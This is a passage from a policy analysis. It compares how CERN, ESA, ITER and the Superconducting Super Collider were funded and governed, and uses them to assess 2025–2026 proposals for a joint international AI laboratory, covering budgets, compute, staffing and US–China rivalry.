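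The evidence that the rule keeps governments willing to pay is indirect but fairly strong. At their November 2025 meeting, members committed about €22 billion for three years, up from about €17 billion at the previous meeting. Security worries after Russia's invasion of Ukraine explain part of the increase, but finance ministries would be very unlikely to commit this much to optional programmes if all the contracts went to France, Germany and Italy.

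ESA has begun to loosen the rule. A company that wins a contract will be able to choose where to spend the money, first for launches and later for satellites, according to Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* (2024). ESA's leaders have also proposed adjusting each country's contribution to match the contracts its companies win. In the example, Arvia would then pay €70 million, Belmark €25 million and Cormont €5 million. The satellite would again cost €100 million, but only if Arvia's parliament agreed to provide another €20 million after the competition.

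A joint compute organisation could not copy ESA's rule for most of its spending. If about 65 per cent of the money goes on servers and networking from outside the member countries, ESA-style contracts could return at most the other 35 per cent, and the country that hosts the computer would get much of that. Computing hours are a better form of return, because the organisation can divide them exactly. LUMI's owners already share hours according to what each country paid.

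### ITER: parts instead of cash

ITER's partners are China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. The partners mostly contribute in kind, by making components at home and shipping them to France. Each partner wanted its own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they split up the production of single components. For example, six of them made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets.

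A loan can cover a late cash contribution, but it can't replace a missing reactor part. If seven partners each have an 80 per cent chance of delivering on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that everything arrives on time is 21 per cent. ITER's central organisation in France has to fit the parts together, but it doesn't control the factories or the contracts. To change a design, it may have to negotiate with several partners over the change and who pays for it.

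In-kind contributions also make the total cost hard to establish. ITER credits each component at a value agreed in advance, and a partner that spends more pays the difference itself. This protects the other partners from its overruns, but nobody has a complete set of accounts. When the partners signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the whole construction to cost about €5 billion. In July 2024, ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, announced that the latest delay would cost an extra €5 billion, but he wouldn't estimate the total because of the complexity of in-kind funding, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

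| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma (a brief test) | 2025 | dropped as a separate step |
| Start of research | after further assembly | 2034 |
| Full plasma current | 2033 | 2036 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a power station | 2035 | 2039 |

The two later milestones slipped by three and four years, which is a fairer measure of the latest delay than the figure of about a decade in news reports. Those reports compared the old start date of 2025 with the new one of 2034, but the cancelled test had little scientific value, according to ITER (2024), and the machine that starts in 2034 will be more complete. The project as a whole is still very late, since the agreement's original date for first plasma was 2016.

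In-kind supply is only part of the reason for ITER's new plan. In slides published by the International Energy Agency, ITER's deputy head, Alain Bécoulet, lists late delivery of components, including the vacuum vessel that will hold the plasma, among the causes. Some parts also arrived with faults, and ITER had to repair welding surfaces and replace cooling pipes. Many components are the first of their kind, so a single well-funded buyer would also have had trouble.

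ITER's progress has improved since the change of plan. Barabaschi (2025) credits a reorganisation, revised contracts and a better relationship with the nuclear regulator. ITER completed 99 per cent of the work scheduled for 2024 and got about 14 per cent more work for its money than budgeted. Both figures are relative to its new, less demanding plan, but they are still better than those of a project in crisis.

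CERN has a milder version of the same problem. Its upgrade of the LHC uses magnets from Japan and superconducting cavities from the United States, and both are late. The late cavities are delaying assembly work in Canada. But CERN already has a working machine and pays for most of the upgrade in cash. In June 2026 it still expected to begin the main installation work in July.

### The American payment record

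The United States has been ITER's least predictable partner. It left the project in 1998, during the design stage, and returned in 2003. For 2008, the first full budget year after the ITER agreement took effect, the administration asked Congress for $160 million and received less than $11 million. In later years the United States fell behind on its cash contributions but kept making components.

The United States contributed more than $2.9 billion to ITER between 2007 and 2023, adjusted for inflation, or about 9 per cent of the international total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER*. Congress provided another $240 million for 2024, about 30 per cent of the Energy Department's budget for fusion research. That large share explains much of the difficulty in funding ITER, because American fusion scientists whose grants come from the same budget have a reason to oppose it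 whenever money is short.

The ITER treaty didn't prevent Congress from paying late, but it probably helped restore US funding. The United States had factories working on the project and a claim to all of its results, and it would have owed its share of construction even if it had left. A partner in a one-off purchase would have had less to lose by withdrawing.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

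The United States sought foreign money for its own particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, which President Reagan approved in 1987. Its ring in Texas would have been 87 kilometres around, compared with 27 kilometres for the LHC. The Energy Department hoped that other countries would contribute about $1.7 billion. India promised $50 million, but Japan, the most important potential partner, never committed. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel.

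The missing foreign money was only one cause. The estimated cost had grown from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion, the Cold War was over, and Congress wanted to reduce the deficit. Even with the full $1.7 billion from abroad and another $1 billion that Texas had promised, the federal government would have had to pay more than $8 billion. But without the foreign money, opponents could point out that no other large country thought the machine worth paying for.

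The way the United States sought foreign money for the Superconducting Super Collider made a refusal likely. American officials had chosen the design and the site before they looked seriously for partners, and had presented the project at home as a way to keep the United States ahead. Japan would have paid for a machine in Texas that it had not helped to plan. Europe was already planning the LHC, which could reuse an existing tunnel and organisation. In 1997 the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to the LHC, mostly as equipment and work by American laboratories and universities.

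### Scoring the four cases

| | Did the money arrive? | Was there a working facility? | Did researchers use the results? | Did members stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Yes | Yes, though the LHC opened about three years late | Yes | Nearly all |
| ESA | Yes | Mostly, with some long delays | Yes | Yes |
| ITER | Mostly, sometimes late | Not yet | Too early | Nearly all |
| Super Collider | Very little from abroad | No | No | No major partner joined |

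Two countries have left CERN, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969, both largely because of the cost. Spain rejoined in 1983. ITER has kept all seven partners, even after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the United Kingdom, which had taken part through the EU, decided in 2023 to pursue its own fusion programme instead.

CERN and ESA passed all or most of the tests with different rules on national return, so strict return isn't a condition of success. In both, unlike in ITER, members contribute mainly cash and a central organisation places the contracts. ITER is also attempting something harder than most of what CERN and ESA have built, so we can't attribute its whole delay to the way its partners contribute.

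CERN, ESA and ITER are famous, and most famous joint organisations are the ones that survived. ESA's predecessor in rocket development, the European Launcher Development Organisation, had a treaty, a budget and a division of work that pleased its main members. Britain built the first stage of the organisation's Europa rocket, France the second and Germany the third. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and the governments dropped the rocket and folded the organisation into ESA. Many other proposals never got as far as a treaty. A government that copied CERN's features could therefore be copying features that the failures shared, and a new joint organisation is less likely to do as well as CERN than CERN's record suggests.

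## Proposals for a joint international AI laboratory

Politicians and researchers who want countries to work on AI together, including European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, often call for a "CERN for AI", but people use the label for very different things. The Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used it, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Some would supply compute to researchers, and others would test models for safety or build frontier models. The most ambitious proposals would also forbid anyone else to build frontier models. The EU's existing scheme has a pilot budget of €107 million, while one think tank's plan for a European laboratory would cost up to €35 billion.

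### Compute and grants for researchers

The Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) on 3 November 2025, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025). RAISE is a "virtual institute" that pools existing researchers, data and computers instead of building a new centre. Much of its work will apply AI to other fields, for example to improve cancer treatment and predict the impact of earthquakes more accurately. The pilot's €107 million comes from Horizon Europe, and another €600 million from the same programme will pay for access to the gigafactories, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. The first gigafactories probably won't open until about the end of 2028. It is unclear whether the €600 million is part of the €1 billion that the EU had already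 committed to the gigafactories.

RAISE also supports research on AI itself. DevelopmentAid's *Apply AI* lists a €17 million call for this part of the pilot. That is a little over half the size of the Alignment Project, and research on AI covers much more than alignment. At the end of August 2026, RAISE was still in its pilot phase and the Commission was recruiting scientists for an advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). RAISE's expansion depends on the EU's 2028–2034 budget, according to CDE Almería's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*.

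EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes RAISE as a planned "CERN for AI". The comparison overstates the pilot's scale, because its budget is less than a tenth of what CERN's members contribute in a year. Science|Business's *The European Commission is playing with words* calls instead for a single pan-European research centre.

Current AI, another international scheme, is a grant-making foundation. Its first backers in February 2025 included France, Google, Salesforce and several charities (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). It started with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *New partnership to promote public interest AI*). Its purpose is open and accountable AI for public benefit, including better datasets for areas such as health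 care. Some of that work could make AI safer, but alignment isn't its main aim.

### A European laboratory with borrowed hours

On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which is much closer to a joint laboratory. The seven states plan to pool computing time in a consortium under EU law, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The consortium will own a non-profit company that hires the researchers, chooses the projects and divides the computing time among those projects. Other states can join later.

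Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and expects the laboratory to start work in the second quarter of 2027. That total includes €800 million over five years that private partners, including the American chip company AMD and Germany's Schwarz Digits, have pledged in a mix of money, computing time and engineering help. Libnanews points out that the launch statement doesn't specify how much cash the laboratory will receive.

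The seven governments are considering a contribution of 100 million chip-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. At €1.37 an hour, the price in the earlier gigafactory example, this would be worth €137 million a year. It would cover three 60-day training runs a year, each using 20,000 chips, if one site could supply that many at once. The governments haven't yet announced which machines they will use or how much each country will provide.

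The announced research directions are models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. A safety programme could use the same structure and would need fewer hours.

### A laboratory for safety research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would bring together leading researchers and give them compute, engineers and access to companies' models to study how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. The eleven co-authors, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, expected the British and American governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project, with more countries joining later. They compare it to CERN and ITER but don't think governments have to run it. They propose no budget, and no group of governments has since funded a laboratory of this kind.

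Ho and colleagues leave open whether the joint project they propose would be the most effective way to do the research. It might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced models, where they can see problems early and persuade colleagues to fix them, though joint appointments would help. Companies might also refuse access to their models, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, use its answers to build an imitation or learn how to build another like it.

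### Building frontier models together

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has a much more detailed plan for a laboratory that would build its own models. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Per year, that is about eight times what CERN's members contribute.

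The founders would be EU and European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less, and could use cloud services and share in less sensitive research. Each full member would have a political representative on the board. Votes would be partly weighted by contributions, and major decisions would need a supermajority. The board could suspend or expel a member that shared technology without permission. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, while the laboratory's own staff would do work that needs tight security.

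Petropoulos and colleagues want the laboratory to be an EU joint undertaking, partly because one such undertaking, EuroHPC, began operating only ten months after the Commission proposed it. The EU, member governments and companies would supply most of the initial funding, and the laboratory could later earn money by licensing its models and renting out spare compute. Nobody has committed money to this plan. The think tank's *Raise the bar* suggests that RAISE could become the laboratory's research hub if the EU designs it well.

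The plan, published in early 2025, cited the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that the richest developer doesn't always win. That is a fair point, but the gap in spending has grown since. The plan's full €35 billion is less than 6 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026 alone. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new public laboratory would stay two or three generations behind unless the companies paused.

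The case for trying anyway became stronger in June 2026, when the US government shut down Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), the government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons but used export controls, so US allies lost access too. Leicht argues that if the best models give their owners a decisive advantage and other countries can't rely on America for access, those countries need their own frontier model, however much it costs. He still considers agreements with the United States the best option, and thinks middle powers aren't currently set up to compete at the frontier.

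Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* outlines a "CERN for AI" but leaves open its goals, which countries would take part, and whether it would start from scratch or build on existing companies. A "Frontier AI Collaborative", also described by Ho and colleagues, could buy or develop advanced AI for countries that can't afford their own. Governments could offer membership in return for stricter regulation. But many of these countries would need education and infrastructure before they could benefit, and a model powerful enough to attract them might also be dangerous to distribute.

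### A monopoly on the most advanced work

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making one laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most valuable human work. Member states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation outside the laboratory and require cloud companies to block them. They would also restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would remain legal.

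The laboratory would first try to build provably safe versions of existing models. It would move on to more capable ones only if it succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for new ideas. Its computers would have no internet connection, and its researchers would undergo background checks and promise not to work on similar projects after leaving. All members would share the benefits, but only a small group would have access to the most sensitive research.

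The suggested limit is 10²⁴ operations. If each of JUPITER's chips sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the machine would reach that limit in a little over a day. Governments would therefore have to police many public supercomputers and small companies as well as the largest developers. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as methods improved. They set aside whether such a ban is politically possible and state no budget. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal together with a global cap on compute.

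*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that CERN is a poor model for AGI because people will use AGI mainly for commerce. It prefers Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to build and own a global satellite communications system. The United States held 61 per cent at first, and members' shares later followed their use of the network. Forethought considers Intelsat proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. However, the United States had a clear lead in satellites and chose to share it. It would have to make the same choice for AI, with far more money at stake for its companies.

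Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty. A small group of democracies would found the project and hold a temporary monopoly on AGI, which is meant to give them time to slow down and work on alignment. Votes would be tied to ownership, under rules meant to prevent any one country from controlling the result. The note is unfinished, and its author doesn't plan to continue it.

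| Scheme | Budget | Members | Who decides | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | €107 million for the pilot, €600 million for gigafactory access | EU, through its research programmes | The Commission, with scientific advisers | Yes, for the pilot |
| Current AI | $400 million, with a target of $2.5 billion | France, companies and charities among its backers | A foundation | $400 million announced |
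| EFAI | Over €1 billion, partly in kind | Seven EU states | A consortium of states, which owns the laboratory | €800 million in private pledges |
| AI Safety Project | None stated | Governments, companies and civil society | Left open | No |
| Centre for Future Generations | €30–35 billion over three years | EU and EEA, UK, Switzerland, Canada | National representatives with partly weighted votes | No |
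| Forethought's project | No agreed sum | A small group of democracies | Members, with votes tied to ownership | No |
| MAGIC | None stated | States that sign its treaty | Left open | No |

### Models, staff and chips

A laboratory that only studies safety depends on models built by others. Ho and colleagues think researchers can develop many tests just by querying a model. For research on a model's internal workings, the weights of an older model are often enough, and companies have less reason to protect those. The laboratory would still miss problems that appear only in the newest systems. It would also need the consent of the developer's government, since the Fable 5 shutdown showed that a government can withdraw access even if the company is willing to provide it.

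A laboratory that builds its own models avoids this dependence but needs far more chips. Petropoulos and colleagues assume that AI chips last four years on average, whereas CERN's main collider started up in 2008 and is still producing results. If 65 per cent of their €25 billion for data centres went on servers and networking, as in Alphabet's recent spending, members would have to spend about €16 billion every four years to replace this equipment. That is €4 billion a year, about three times the total annual contributions to CERN. The plan acknowledges that the first €35 billion couldn't sustain the laboratory indefinitely.

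Pay causes different problems for the two kinds of laboratory. Employing 200 researchers at €1 million each would cost either one €200 million a year. This is about 2 per cent of the model-building laboratory's yearly spending, so its main obstacle is public pay rules, from which the think tank wants it exempted. For a safety laboratory, the sum itself would be a problem, because it is more than six times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Higher pay would also draw more researchers away from the companies' safety teams. Hiring can be slow even when there is money. EuroHPC missed its recruitment target in 2023, ending up with 36 employees, and blamed a shortage of specialists and its small administrative staff.

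### Whether countries can share safety research separately

Countries have a strong reason to share safety research even with rivals. If a Chinese company loses control of an AI system, the damage could spread to the United States, so an American method for detecting deception in models is more useful to Americans if Chinese developers use it too. Sharing a method for training more capable models, however, would make a rival stronger. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest publishing safety findings for everyone and letting members own or license other inventions with commercial value. Countries can also benefit from published safety research without helping to pay for it, which is an argument for funding it jointly.

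The objection is that one discovery can advance both safety and capabilities. Hausenloy and colleagues give an example that counts against their own plan. Their laboratory might find a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, which would be easier to understand and control. But other developers could apply the method to the largest models and make them much more capable. If the method halved the compute needed for a given result, a country with 10,000 accelerators could train as if it had 20,000.

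*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety research could spread technology with dangerous uses and give leading companies less reason to do their own safety research. It says a joint project would still have large benefits and recommends restricted membership, strong information security and roles for the companies' researchers.

How serious the overlap is depends on the work. The judgements in this table are rough.

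| Work | Access it needs | What a rival could gain | Can countries share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions of AI accidents | None | Very little | Yes |
| Tests for deceptive behaviour | Queries | A way to train models to pass the tests | Mostly |
| Tests of whether a model helps build weapons | Queries, sometimes with safeguards off | Dangerous information | Only with trusted partners |
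| Study of a model's internal workings | Weights | Details of the model's design | Methods yes, weights no |
| New training methods | Weights and a lot of compute | More capable models | Often not |

The overlap is a good reason to review results before publication, but a weak reason to reject joint safety research. A joint laboratory could start with the work that is easiest to share. For riskier projects, someone has to decide what to release, and the country with the leading companies would probably want a veto. MAGIC would vet findings before showing them even to researchers in its own member states. Such checks keep dangerous knowledge secure, but also delay safety methods that developers elsewhere need.

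### Secrecy and the rivalry between the United States and China

CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the organisation to make its results public. A joint laboratory for frontier models could hardly accept the same rules, because its members would want to use some results in their companies and armed forces and keep others from their enemies. EFAI has promised open science but also hopes to create companies, and hasn't yet decided on what terms it will publish its results and models, according to Libnanews. If a university expects free use of a model and an industrial partner expects exclusive rights, it is better to settle this before the partner pays.

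The proposals deal with the US-China rivalry in different ways. MAGIC needs both countries, because a ban that excluded one would leave that country free to continue alone. The two cooperate on ITER, but a fusion experiment gives neither an obvious military advantage. Forethought's group of democracies would be easier to assemble, but its monopoly would last only while China couldn't catch up or agreed not to try. The Centre for Future Generations leaves both countries out of the founding group, so its laboratory would have to compete with both. A safety laboratory would have more options, because it could admit Chinese and American researchers to some projects without giving them access to the rest.

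### The calls for cooperation in 2026

Several appeals in 2026 asked governments to slow or control frontier AI, but they did little to fund research. Twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. The signatories included Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the UK. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as "just a call to action", but also as a promising sign that such countries are learning to coordinate. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, separately promised to lead work on a global agreement.

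Middle powers have limited influence over the companies that build AI models. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an unnamed policy adviser at a June meeting in Ottawa wanted a coalition because "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some choice over the technology they use.

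Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. None of these steps requires a joint laboratory, though the evaluators would need many of the same scarce experts as a laboratory would.

Later that month, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, Axios reported. Their public announcements cover talks but not a joint research budget. The dialogue could still help researchers if the two governments agreed on which safety tests and accident reports their institutes may exchange. Exchanging these would cost very little and wouldn't require either country to hand over a model.
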